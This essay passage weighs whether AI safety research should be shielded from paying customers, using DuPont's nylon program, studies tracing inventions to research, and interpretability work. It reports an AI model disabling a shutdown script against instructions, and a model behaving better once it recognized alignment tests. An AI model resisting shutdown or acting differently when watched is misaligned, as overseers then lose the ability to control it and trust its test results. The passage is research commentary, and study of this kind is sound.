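In AI safety, the case for keeping research apart from customers is often about incentives. Kat Woods, a co-founder of the nonprofit Nonlinear, thinks that nonprofits distort their founders' incentives slightly and for-profits do so "massively". *Why AI Safety should be for-profit* quotes her reasoning, though the essay mostly disagrees with her. She argues that customers want something that improves their own lives right away and usually don't care whether the purchase makes the world better. Supporters of startups often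 point out how fast a company can grow, but Woods thinks speed doesn't matter if the company is going in the wrong direction.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, worries more about founders fooling themselves. The same essay quotes his fear that "it's very easy to rationalize all of these decisions in the moment" and so get stuck on a bad path. For example, a startup might put off a study of deception for three months to finish a privacy filter, and hire privacy engineers to build it. Another privacy contract would then be the obvious way to pay their salaries. Woods and Hobbhahn both describe a danger, but neither indicates how often founders succumb to it.

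Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, offers a technical reason to protect work that has no immediate use. In a December 2025 essay, published shortly after Google DeepMind's team had turned to more practical methods, he defended the goal of fully reverse-engineering AI models. He argues that two very different explanations can fit the same behavior. For example, a model that seems honest may be honest, or it may be scheming and hiding it. He compares this to debugging software. A programmer who prints a few values at a time slowly forms a picture of the program that may be wrong, while opening a debugger can show him that several of his assumptions were false.

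Gao also expects future systems to be quite different from current ones, which he thinks makes it more important to know why a method works.

A month earlier, he and his colleagues had published an example of such research. They trained small language models with almost all the connections set to zero, so that each part could affect only a few others. Then they chose very simple tasks, such as ending a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it, and removed everything the model didn't need for the task. What remained was small enough to follow step by step. No customer would want these models, because they take at least a hundred times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. OpenAI paid for the work anyway, even though it has many customers. This gives the research some protection from commercial demands, but managers can withdraw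 it whenever they like.

Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence on this principle in June 2024, to make a safe superintelligence and nothing else. In its opening statement, the company promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and said its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave it about $3 billion in its first year, although it had no product.

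By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about avoiding products altogether. He said in an interview that the company might release something earlier, partly because the work could take longer than planned and partly because people need to see powerful AI to take it seriously. These reasons are respectable, but Hobbhahn warns about reasons of this sort. The company had also published almost none of its research, so outsiders could not tell whether its distance from customers had produced any understanding. Polanyi wanted scientists to be free of direction so that they could respond to one another's results. A secretive laboratory frees its scientists from direction but withholds their results from scientists elsewhere.

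### DuPont pays for pure science

DuPont is a better test because its results are public and historians have had decades to study them. In December 1926 Charles Stine, who ran its chemical department, proposed that the company fund "pure science work" to discover new facts, instead of only applying known ones. According to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*, he argued that this would improve DuPont's prestige and make it easier to hire good chemists, and he listed possible practical results last. The executive committee agreed in March 1927. Distillations' *Nylon* gives the budget as $25,000 a month, and says Stine was also allowed to hire 25 chemists and got a new building, which the staff soon called Purity Hall.

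Stine had trouble filling it because academics did not believe that a company would leave them alone. Wallace Carothers, a young chemist at Harvard, turned down the first approach and came only once he was convinced that he could work on whatever interested him. DuPont also nearly doubled his salary. He started in February 1928 and chose to study polymers, the large molecules in rubber, silk and cotton.

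Chemists disagreed about what polymers were. Hermann Staudinger in Germany thought they were long chains held together by ordinary chemical bonds, and Polanyi and others had found evidence for this. Many eminent chemists believed they were clusters of small molecules held together by some unknown force. Staudinger mostly took natural polymers apart, but Carothers decided to build polymers using reactions that chemists already understood, so he would know what bonds held them together.

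He used small molecules with a reactive group at each end. An acid group reacts with an alcohol group to form a link and releases a molecule of water. If one ingredient has acid groups at both ends and the other has alcohol groups at both ends, each new link leaves free ends that can react again, so the chain keeps growing.

Carothers later published a formula for how long the chains become. Start with N small molecules, half of each kind, so that there are N acid groups in total. When a fraction p of those groups has reacted, pN links have formed. Each link turns two molecules into one, so N(1 − p) molecules are left, and the average chain contains

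X = 1 / (1 − p)

of the original small molecules. If 95% of the groups have reacted, which most chemists would consider an excellent result, the average chain is only 20 units long. At 99% it is 100 units. The formula assumes equal amounts of the two ingredients and no chains that close into rings, but it doesn't depend on which acid or alcohol the chemist uses.

It also explains why Carothers got stuck. His first polyesters had molecular weights (roughly, a molecule's mass relative to that of a hydrogen atom) of no more than about 5,000. The reaction released water, which broke some of the links again and kept p down. In the spring of 1930 his colleague Julian Hill ran the reaction in a molecular still, a new device that removed the water, and reached about 12,000. Making chains three times as long requires reducing the share of unreacted ends to a third of what it was.

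Hill touched the hot material with a glass rod and pulled out a thread. Once it cooled, he could stretch it to four times its length, which lined up the molecules and made the thread strong and elastic. Two years of almost complete freedom had given DuPont a way to make very long molecules, good evidence about what they were, and the first fully synthetic fiber. Other chemists could apply the method and the formula to polymers that Carothers never made, so this was understanding by any reasonable test.

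It was not yet a tool. The new fibers melted in boiling water, which is a serious fault in clothing.

### Bolton's steering

In 1930 Elmer Bolton took over the chemical department from Stine. He thought research should have a definite application, and he had wanted a synthetic rubber for years. Science History Institute's *Wallace Hume Carothers* recounts that Bolton asked Carothers to look into a polymer of acetylene that might lead to one. The chemistry came from Julius Nieuwland, a priest who taught at Notre Dame. That spring Arnold Collins, one of Carothers's assistants, was purifying a sample when he found a little unknown liquid, which he set aside. A few days later it had turned solid, and it bounced when he took it out of its container. DuPont was selling it within two years and later named it neoprene.

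Nylon needed more direction. Carothers tried replacing the alcohols with amines (nitrogen compounds), found the results no more useful, and stopped. By 1933 nobody at DuPont was working on fully synthetic fibers. Bolton was convinced a good one was possible, and in early 1934 he talked Carothers into trying again. Within about a year the group had two candidates. Carothers preferred 5,10, but Bolton chose 6,6 because DuPont could make its ingredients from benzene, which was plentiful. One of those ingredients had never been made outside a laboratory, and the fiber had to be spun from a melt so hot it was close to breaking down. By the time factory construction began in 1938, more than 230 chemists and engineers had worked on nylon at a cost of $27 million, enough to fund Stine's program for ninety years at $25,000 a month.

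The contributions of freedom and steering are fairly easy to tell apart. Carothers's freedom led to the theory, the method of building long chains, and the discovery that drawn threads become strong. DuPont's rayon researchers were not looking for any of these, although the company spent $1 million on improving rayon in 1934 alone. Bolton's steering led to the decision to resume after Carothers had given up, the choice of a fiber that DuPont could afford to manufacture, and the years of engineering. Neoprene owes less to freedom, because Bolton supplied the question and much of the rest came from luck and a careful assistant's work.

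The science also continued under Bolton's steering. DuPont hired Paul Flory in 1934, after Bolton had taken charge, and Flory's mathematical model of how polymer chains grow helped the engineers control the nylon reaction. Flory won the 1974 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on polymers. Carothers died in 1937, before nylon went on sale, and nobody can know what he would have discovered if Bolton had left him alone.

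Most of DuPont's other successes did not begin in Purity Hall. *The Origins of the Basic Inventions* (Mueller, 1962) lists the company's 25 most important new products and processes between 1920 and 1950. DuPont bought the rights to rayon and cellophane from French companies, and two ways of making a gasoline additive came from General Motors and Standard Oil. Arrow would predict this reliance on outside inventions, since a company can often buy knowledge for less than it costs to discover. Working out how to make cellophane moistureproof also cost very little. But nylon is the only product on the list with the highest rating for importance, and it came from the one program that nobody could have justified by its expected sales.

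### The search for new nylons

After the Second World War, DuPont's executives spent heavily on fundamental research in the hope of finding "new nylons", as Hounshell and John Kenly Smith describe in their history of the company's research. Radar and the atomic bomb had increased faith in basic science. The company kept spending for about fifteen years while the returns shrank. Hounshell thinks the company had forgotten how much of nylon's success depended on engineering, manufacturing and knowledge of the market.

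In the 1960s DuPont tried to make up for this with a program of new ventures, which went so badly that the company had to borrow money for the first time. One famous failure of the period was Corfam, a synthetic leather for shoes. Kanigel's *All Shortcomings Have Been Eliminated* traces the research behind it to the 1930s. DuPont launched Corfam in 1963 with nylon in mind and dropped it eight years later.

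These were commercial failures, but someone who wants understanding should judge the research differently. In the 1960s DuPont's scientists published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT's and Caltech's combined, according to NBER's *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*. A count of papers doesn't show much about how many contained an explanation as general as Carothers's, but this was clearly serious science. But DuPont had paid for it expecting products. The company's annual output of papers fell from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while its patents more than doubled. The following year, it merged its central research organization into another part of the company.

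Some other companies had begun to demand commercial relevance much sooner, after seeing how much of their research was benefiting others. Hounshell, in *The Dynamics of Old-Economy Industrial Research and Development and the Entrepreneurial Economy*, dates this change to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when Nelson and Arrow were writing.

### Who would notice a pointless question?

Supporters of startups complain that grants let clever people spend years on questions that don't matter without anybody noticing. The same can happen in any research sheltered from customers. DuPont's postwar experience lends this objection some support, and Hounshell blames part of the company's trouble on executives who could no longer judge the science they were funding.

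Polanyi answered that other scientists would notice. No one understands more than a small part of science, but each scientist can judge work in neighboring fields, and these overlapping areas of judgment keep standards similar across science. He admitted that scientists sometimes suppress good work, but he thought the risk worth taking because the alternative was a flood of bad work. His example was Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist who reported in 1947 that hydrogen atoms gave a metal wire an impossible amount of energy. Other physicists ignored the experiment even though they could find nothing wrong with it, and Polanyi thought they missed nothing by doing so.

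Judgment by peers is a weak safeguard in a field as small as interpretability, where the judges may share the same blind spots. Peers would also have been unreliable judges of Carothers's work in 1928, when many of the best chemists did not believe that long molecules existed.

Predictions are a better check because they don't depend on anyone's reputation. Carothers could predict that removing water would lengthen his chains, and Hill could measure whether it did. Gao's circuits can be tested the same way. If the few remaining parts explain how the model closes a quotation, removing them from the full model should ruin its performance on that task, and those parts alone should be able to do it. His group ran both tests, and the circuits passed.

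But a successful prediction shows that an explanation is true, not that it is worth having. Researchers could explain perfectly how a small model matches quotation marks and be no closer to recognizing a large model that lies. Somebody has to care about the second problem and keep asking whether work on the first is helping to solve it. At DuPont that person was Bolton, who knew enough chemistry to understand what Carothers had found and could wait years for a product. Polanyi would have disliked a manager having a use in mind, but Bolton was not a customer.

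### Who directed Purity Hall

Stine picked the five fields the program would cover, and Carothers picked his own problem. This arrangement lasted about two years. From 1930, Bolton increasingly chose the goals, though Carothers still decided much of how to reach them.

DuPont paid for the program entirely from profits on its other products, so no outside customer could cancel it. The executive committee could, and the Depression gave it a reason to. In 1930 the committee had tied research spending to sales, but it soon found that department heads were cutting research to improve their results. In 1934 it dropped the formula and decided to judge research proposals on their merits, a policy that lasted until the mid-1960s. The committee had also considered several ways to calculate the return on basic research and rejected them all, although it normally expected a 15% return before building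 a factory.

DuPont let Carothers publish his research, and in 1931 he and Hill described their first fibers to the American Chemical Society. The company applied for a patent the same year. But it said nothing publicly about nylon until it had the nylon patent in September 1938.

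## Does work on practical tasks lead to deep understanding?

Nylon, the transistor and Irwin's theory of cracks are single cases, and anyone can choose a case that supports their view of research. In the 1960s and 1970s, three groups tried to be more systematic by each tracing a set of successful inventions back to the research behind them. They wanted to know how much useful things owe to basic research, which is almost the reverse of whether practical work leads to understanding. But they also recorded why people had done the research, and those records help answer the second question.

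### Twenty weapons and five inventions

Between 1945 and 1963 the US military spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and it had to answer the suggestion that NASA and the National Science Foundation could supply much of the same knowledge. The Defense Department set up Project Hindsight to find out what the money had bought. Teams mostly of military scientists and engineers studied twenty weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo, a howitzer and a cargo plane (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project Hindsight*, final report, 1969).

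Each team compared a weapon with its predecessor and listed what was new. It then asked the engineers where each new component or technique had come from, interviewed the people they named, and repeated this until it reached whoever first had the idea. The teams counted "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work that first tested it. With about three months per weapon, they documented 710 events, probably a third to a half of those they could have found.

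Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the study, summarized the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. A recognized defense need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research that aimed to extend knowledge without an assigned problem to solve.

Hindsight's other sixty or so scientific events are more relevant to whether practical work leads to understanding than the 0.3% people usually cite. Its teams classified an event as science only if it was mathematics or dealt with natural phenomena, so these events were not engineering work, yet nearly all of them began with a problem someone needed to solve. The final report singles out four bodies of scientific work that many of the weapons depended on: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket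 propulsion, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were "acutely aware" of the problems design engineers faced. Kelly had organized Bell Labs in much this way, and both information theory and the transistor started there.

The study could hardly have found much undirected science, though, because the teams looked only at what had changed since the predecessor, usually a system 10 to 20 years older, and only at work done after 1945. Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electromagnetism didn't count, since both the old missile and the new one relied on them. Sherwin and Isenson noted that even highly applied research often took five to ten years to be used in a weapon, and acknowledged that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more.

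Defenders of basic research were alarmed anyway. Daniel Greenberg, who covered the study for Science, reported that a draft had called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". The passage changed after the National Science Foundation and the White House science office expressed concern.

The National Science Foundation then paid for a study of its own, which researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology published in 1968 as TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). It covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (compounds that early computers used for memory), and matrix isolation (a way to study unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). The researchers traced the origins of these innovations as far back as the 1850s and found roughly 340 events. About 70%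 were "nonmission" research, which people had done for the sake of knowledge. Such research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

The history of ferrites begins with work on the chemistry of crystals in 1895. It continues, with gaps of many years, through ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, and ends with their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. A search covering only the 20 years before that use would have missed nearly four decades of this history.

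To see how much this matters, suppose an invention drew on ten events. Six were applied research done in the 15 years before the invention, and four were basic research done 25, 30, 40 and 45 years before it.

| How far back the search goes | Events found | Basic events | Basic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 35 years | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 50 years | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Every row covers the same history. Searching back as far as Newton would further raise the share credited to basic research, so neither study could have found a correct percentage.

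The time window explains most of the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES, but the choice of cases also contributed. Hindsight's teams mostly studied improvements to existing things, while TRACES covered new kinds of things. Two of its five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are instruments for doing science, so scientists naturally figure heavily in their history. The categories also differed, because Hindsight's teams counted developing a new material as technology, whatever the reason for it, while TRACES sorted research by its purpose. Each sponsor got a result it could use. The Defense Department learned that the defense sector had funded 95% of the events, and the National Science Foundation learned that inventions depend on basic research.

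A longer window might have changed Hindsight's result less than its critics supposed. About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, happened after development had started. If most of the new knowledge in an improved missile is that recent, going back another thirty years would add little. However, the teams relied on old files and people's memories, which favor recent events.

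Hindsight also contains some evidence against Polanyi's trust in scientists to judge one another's work. The teams looked at a sample of important contributions that had not come from the recognized experts. In each case, other researchers had known about the approach but disagreed about its merit, and the person who succeeded had left the group and found another funder.

### Heart and lung medicine

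In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson said it was time for medical researchers to "zero in on the targets". Greek and Greek, who argue against using animals in basic research, write in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (2010) that this apparent hostility to basic research led to the third study, by the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anesthesiologist Robert Dripps. The two started from ten major advances in the treatment of heart and lung disease. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* puts the number of publications that contributed to these advances at 2,500. Comroe and Dripps picked 529 key articles from these publications and reported in 1976 that 62% described basic research and 41% had not been clinically oriented when written.

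The gap between 62% and 41% comes from their definition. They counted research as basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an observation, even if the purpose was to treat a patient. Since 62% of the key articles were basic and only 41% had no clinical aim, at least 21% were both basic and clinically oriented, which is at least a third of the basic articles. Of the figures in the three studies, this one comes closest to measuring use-inspired basic research.

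Comroe and Dripps's result depends on their sample, which has serious problems. They relied on a survey to decide which advances mattered, and by some estimates about half of the questionnaires went to basic scientists. In 1987 Richard Smith, later editor of the British Medical Journal, pointed out that their report left out the discovery that smoking causes heart and lung disease. He considered this the most important advance of all for most doctors who treated those diseases.

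Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that it was not repeatable as reported. They then devised another method, in which experts chose the five most important advances in the field and the researchers used publication databases to trace the work behind them. Between 2% and 21% of that work was basic research, with a delay of about 17 years. They warned readers not to make too much of these numbers, because the new method also had significant limitations.

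The time window may also matter. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* cites a study of two recent drugs. The cancer drug ipilimumab depended mainly on 433 publications spanning 46 years, and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor on 355 publications spanning 47 years.

All these studies began with a success and worked backward, so they could not show how much research had led nowhere. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study that worked forward from 101 articles published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, whose authors clearly promised a major medical use for their findings. By 2003, 27 of the promised technologies had reached a published randomized trial, and 19 had done well in at least one. Five were in licensed use, and only one of those was widely used. Articles with an author from industry were ten times as likely to lead to experiments on people.

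Both kinds of result can be true, because nearly every important drug may depend on some basic research while very little basic research leads to a drug. The success of ipilimumab is therefore a good reason to keep basic laboratories open, but it gives a funder little help in choosing among 101 promising papers.

### Patents and grants

Databases later let researchers trace inventions without choosing cases by hand. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles and measured the distance between them in citations. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away, and an article is two steps away if the patent cites only a later article that builds on it. Among articles with at least one citation, 80% led to a patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents led back to an article. For most of these articles and patents,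 the shortest chain was two to four steps long. Computer science was relatively close to patents, and mathematics was the farthest away.

Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that articles with a direct link to a patent tended to have an unusually large influence on other scientists, which suggests that usefulness and depth are not opposites.

Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) compared basic and applied research more directly, using about 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded over 27 years. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced articles that patents later cited. Basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in their chance of being cited in a patent. By this measure, applied projects did no worse than basic ones, but officials who favored them in the hope of more inventions would have gained nothing.

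But a patent citation does not measure understanding. Inventors, lawyers and patent examiners add citations for legal reasons, and may cite an article for a recipe or a table of data that explains nothing. The best explanations can also go uncited. An engineer who designs a receiver around the Johnson–Nyquist formula for noise need not cite the two papers from 1928 behind it, because the formula is in textbooks. Sherwin and Isenson thought undirected science mostly reached engineers this way, through general theories, handbooks and university courses, and a count of citations would miss most of that influence.

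Patent links are also poor evidence on whether practical tasks lead to understanding, because they record what inventors took from science, not what researchers learned from inventors' problems. Customers' money will produce understanding only if researchers also learn something general from those problems. The sixty scientific events in Hindsight and the clinically oriented basic articles in Comroe and Dripps's sample suggest that this happens fairly often, but nobody seems to have measured how often it doesn't.

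### What proxy tasks revealed about sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team allows a closer comparison, because the same researchers tried both ways of working. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained why they now judge their research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, researchers can try to suppress that behavior in a current model that shows it. The team's rule is to choose a task only if success on it would make the researchers believe they are closer to the goal.

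The team came to this view largely through its experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of numbers x from inside a model, turns it into a list of features f, and uses the features to build a reconstruction x̂ of the original numbers. In the simplest version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

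The first part measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second part grows when more features are active, or when they are more strongly active. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Raising λ makes the descriptions shorter and easier to read, but they leave out more of the original.

The team compared sparse autoencoder designs by their reconstruction error for a given number of active features, and found some that did better. But perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before researchers could rely on the features. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that made the method popular, the team felt it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders would ever make models readable.

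The team learned more once it used the sparse autoencoder features for something. For example, it expected a probe that used a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, because it would have fewer accidental patterns to rely on, but it mostly didn't. Goodfire's staff reported similar disappointment in 2026 after working on customers' problems. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model.

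They were better at finding things nobody was looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, were using them to study why models make things up, and came across features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about the person or thing in the question. Artificially changing these features made the model invent answers where it would have admitted ignorance, or say "I don't know" to simple questions. So a model can represent whether it recognizes a name, and this affects whether it answers. This small but real piece of understanding came from open-ended exploration.

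The team decided to work much less on sparse autoencoders. It still considers them useful for exploration, but it found that researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off collecting examples of it. Smith and colleagues doubt they could have reached this conclusion confidently by tracking reconstruction error. The tasks showed where the method helps, but they did not explain why its supposedly cleaner features made worse probes.

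### The model that recognized its tests

The team's main example of practical interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it could misbehave. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. This result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one it chose the most ethical action available.

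Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then compared the activity that two contrasting prompts produced inside the model. The difference gave them a direction that roughly represented the model's awareness of being tested. They steered the model by subtracting this direction while it ran through the tests again, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had worked on for years, did not provide a better direction than this single pair of prompts.

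The 8% doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests are designed to tempt it and steering only partly removed the awareness. Steering can also have side effects, so some of the increase could come from disturbing the model. Lindsey's team found several directions that stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it behave worse. Still, the experiment shows that the 0% was unreliable, which the developers badly needed to know.

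Smith and colleagues conclude that partial understanding can be enough. Lindsey's team repaired a safety test that had stopped working, despite having a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model. This is a strong example of research producing a usable tool, but the understanding it produced is more modest. The researchers had reason to think that the model's awareness of the test was holding the misbehavior down, and they correctly predicted that suppressing this awareness would bring some of the misbehavior back. They did not learn how the model recognizes a test, or whether the same method will work on a model that recognizes tests differently.

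### When a task rewards the wrong thing

Researchers working on a task are rewarded for raising the score, and finding an explanation is often not the easiest way to do that. If Bell Labs had judged Johnson only by how quiet his amplifiers were, he could have gone on improving the vacuum tubes and never found that the rest of the noise came from heat. DeepMind's team encourages a similar approach by telling researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as rewording a prompt, and to build something more complicated only if those fail. This is efficient, but it gives a researcher who solves the task early no reason to continue.

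A high score can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Suppose, using invented numbers, that this detector catches 95 of 100 lies in a test, while one that responds to the deception itself catches 80, so the researchers choose the first. The next model doesn't write its plans in its reasoning, and the chosen detector now catches 10 lies while the rejected one still catches about 80. The researchers could have predicted this only by finding out what each detector was responding to, which is Gao's reason for defending full reverse-engineering.

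The team accepts the danger and tells researchers to keep checking whether someone could do well on a task without advancing the real goal. It also offers a better answer, which is to use a prediction as the task. For instance, some researchers had claimed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer dangerous requests, and it does. In another study, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Those researchers could not do well by improving a number unrelated to the model's goal.

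The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a complete example of such a task. The model was working through a list of math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They predicted that it would comply if told plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority. When they added this instruction, it complied every time.

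The researchers explained the model's resistance without looking inside it, and their explanation correctly predicted a case they had not yet tried. Their task had been to find out why the model resisted. If they had only tried to reduce the resistance, they might have found the same sentence by trial and error and learned much less from it. So the reply holds for tasks that require an explanation or a prediction, but not for those that require only a better detector.

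Two disagreements with people who prefer open-ended research remain. The first is about how long researchers should explore before testing something. DeepMind's team aims for two weeks. Someone who has found no task by then may set one further period, but should otherwise move on. The team argues that long projects usually break down into shorter steps, each with its own test, and that open-ended work without milestones is like "fumbling in the dark". This argument has some merit, since Griffith could burst glass tubes long before anyone had a general theory of cracks. But two weeks is very short, and the team accepts that researchers with unusually good judgment and early access to new models need these limits less.

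Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research, and worries about concentrating on them too much. Even the Sonnet 4.5 work by Lindsey's team began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. A higher rate of misbehavior showed that they had found something, but that rate would have been a terrible target, because researchers could have raised it simply by making the model behave worse.

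Another of Lindsey's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. Researchers led by Christina Lu spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent this character, and only then looked for tasks to test it on. With a two-week limit, they might have stopped before finding this direction. They published the work in January 2026 as *The Assistant Axis*. In two openly available models, keeping the internal activity from moving too far from the assistant character cut harmful answers to one family of jailbreaks by about half, with little loss of ability.

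The other disagreement is about which models are worth studying. DeepMind's team does not consider tiny models a good place to explore, because researchers may end up explaining oddities that no large model shares. It asks for a more convincing reason before anyone starts such a project. This would count against Gao's small circuits and a good deal of successful science. Carothers built simple polymers because natural ones were too complicated to settle the argument about long chains. But his chains followed the same chemistry as silk, and it is much less certain that a small model works like a large one.

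Choosing tasks has become harder in 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February, models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Proxy tasks are tests too, so if a model recognizes one, a good score may show only that the model had identified what the researchers wanted, as happened with Sonnet 4.5. As this becomes more common, researchers need to know more about what is happening inside the model before they can trust their scores.

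### Who set the tasks

Researchers chose all these tasks themselves. DeepMind's team picks a task because it stands in for a problem with future AI systems, and Smith and colleagues advise changing or replacing the task as soon as it no longer represents that problem. The team also chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage, and drops lines of work from which it has stopped learning. Google pays for this work without requiring each project to earn revenue.

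Customers want the task done for its own sake. Rakuten wanted a privacy monitor. Goodfire might learn something about deception from building it, but Rakuten would still want the monitor if the privacy problem turned out to be a poor stand-in for deception. DeepMind's team can switch to a more informative experiment halfway through a task, but Goodfire would have to finish the monitor first.

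## What happened when paying customers set the research program

Rakuten could check whether Goodfire's monitor found private details, but not how much Goodfire learned about AI models while building it, and Rakuten had little reason to pay for that knowledge. Most customers of research are in the same position. Economists have modeled what happens to the part of a job that nobody pays for. There are also records from three governments and one large company that have tied their laboratories more closely to customers since the 1970s.

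### Ten hours and two tasks

Many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure output and a bonus would make people work harder. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that this is because most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. A bonus for the measurable task makes people do more of it, partly by taking time from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

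Suppose a researcher has ten hours. She spends x hours on deliverables and y hours on understanding. The customer can inspect only the deliverables. The total value of her work is √(xy), so each kind of work is worth more when she does more of the other.

| Hours on deliverables (x) | Hours on understanding (y) | Value √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
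| 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the customer pays only for deliverables, the researcher spends all ten hours on them and the value is 0. An even split raises the value to 5. The first protected hour adds 3 of that, and the next four together add only 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how large the bonus for the measurable task should be. Leaving aside the risk that a bonus imposes on the worker, it is

b = B₁ − kB₂

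B₁ is the value of a little more work on deliverables, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on understanding. k is the number of hours of work on understanding that each extra hour on deliverables displaces. At the even split, B₁ and B₂ are both 0.5 and k is 1, so the best bonus is zero and the employer should pay a fixed wage. This works only if the researcher divides her time sensibly without a bonus. Someone who loves theory might spend all ten hours on it, which is also worth nothing.

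The example makes the strong assumptions that the customer sees and pays for only one task and that the researcher cares only about pay, though most researchers also care about their reputation and the question itself. It also multiplies x by y, which makes either task worthless without the other. That is too harsh, because Rakuten can use a privacy monitor even if nobody learned anything from building it. The most important assumption is that the two tasks compete for the same ten hours.

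That last assumption fails if customer work itself produces understanding. Suppose each hour spent on deliverables also yields as much understanding as 12 minutes of research aimed at understanding. Ten hours of deliverables then yield two hours' worth of understanding, and the value is √20, or about 4.5. The best split is worth about 5.6, so paying only for deliverables loses about a fifth of the value instead of all of it. If each hour yields 30 minutes' worth, the best split is to spend all ten hours on deliverables, which is worth √50, or about 7.1.

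The argument about drift is largely about this rate. It was high for Johnson, whose noisy amplifiers led directly to a law of physics. It was probably low for whoever fixed the bugs in Goodfire's handling of Japanese text. Nobody has measured it for a whole laboratory, but the four cases give some idea of what happens when paying customers start to direct the work.

### Rothschild's rule in Britain

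Victor Rothschild, a biologist who had run research at Shell, became head of the British cabinet's policy staff in 1971. That November he proposed that government departments buy applied research, but not basic research, much as a company buys anything else. Under the rule, as summarized in The Spectator (1971), a department would state what it needed, a contractor would do the work if that was possible, and the department would pay for it.

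Until then, most of this money had gone to research councils, which relied on scientists to choose the projects. Rothschild wanted to give part of it to the departments. Parker (2016), in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*, describes how a chief scientist in each department would act as a proxy customer, so the doctors and farmers who would eventually use the research would not order it themselves.

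Many scientists were furious. The Times printed more than 120 letters about the report, and 58% of the roughly 400 formal responses opposed it. Some politicians also doubted that there was a problem to solve. Margaret Thatcher, then education secretary, told Parliament that the Medical Research Council (MRC) had refused no specific request from the health department in five years (Hansard, 1971), but she did not say how many requests the department had made.

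The government went ahead and, over three years from April 1973, moved £10 million from the Agricultural Research Council (53% of its budget) and £5.5 million from the MRC (just under a quarter). The health department then gave almost all of its new power back to the MRC by agreeing to spend the transferred money there, mainly through "broad commissions" that let the MRC choose the projects within a wide field. The department would use specific commissions, in which it stated what it wanted, only if the broad ones failed.

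Government auditors later found that the MRC had accepted commissions worth £10.4 million, 97% of it from the health departments. Only two of the health commissions were specific, and they came to £110,000, about 1% of the health money. Other departments, such as the Home Office, supplied only 3% of the money but placed more than 40 specific commissions.

In 1979 a parliamentary committee concluded that the health department had "largely ceded" the customer's role to the Medical Research Council (MRC). The Treasury wanted the department to start acting as a customer, but the department gave up the money instead, and £13.9 million went back to the science budget for the MRC in April 1981. In return, the MRC promised to keep meeting the health departments' needs and to do more research on health services (Hansard 1980). It did not set up a grants committee for that research until 1986.

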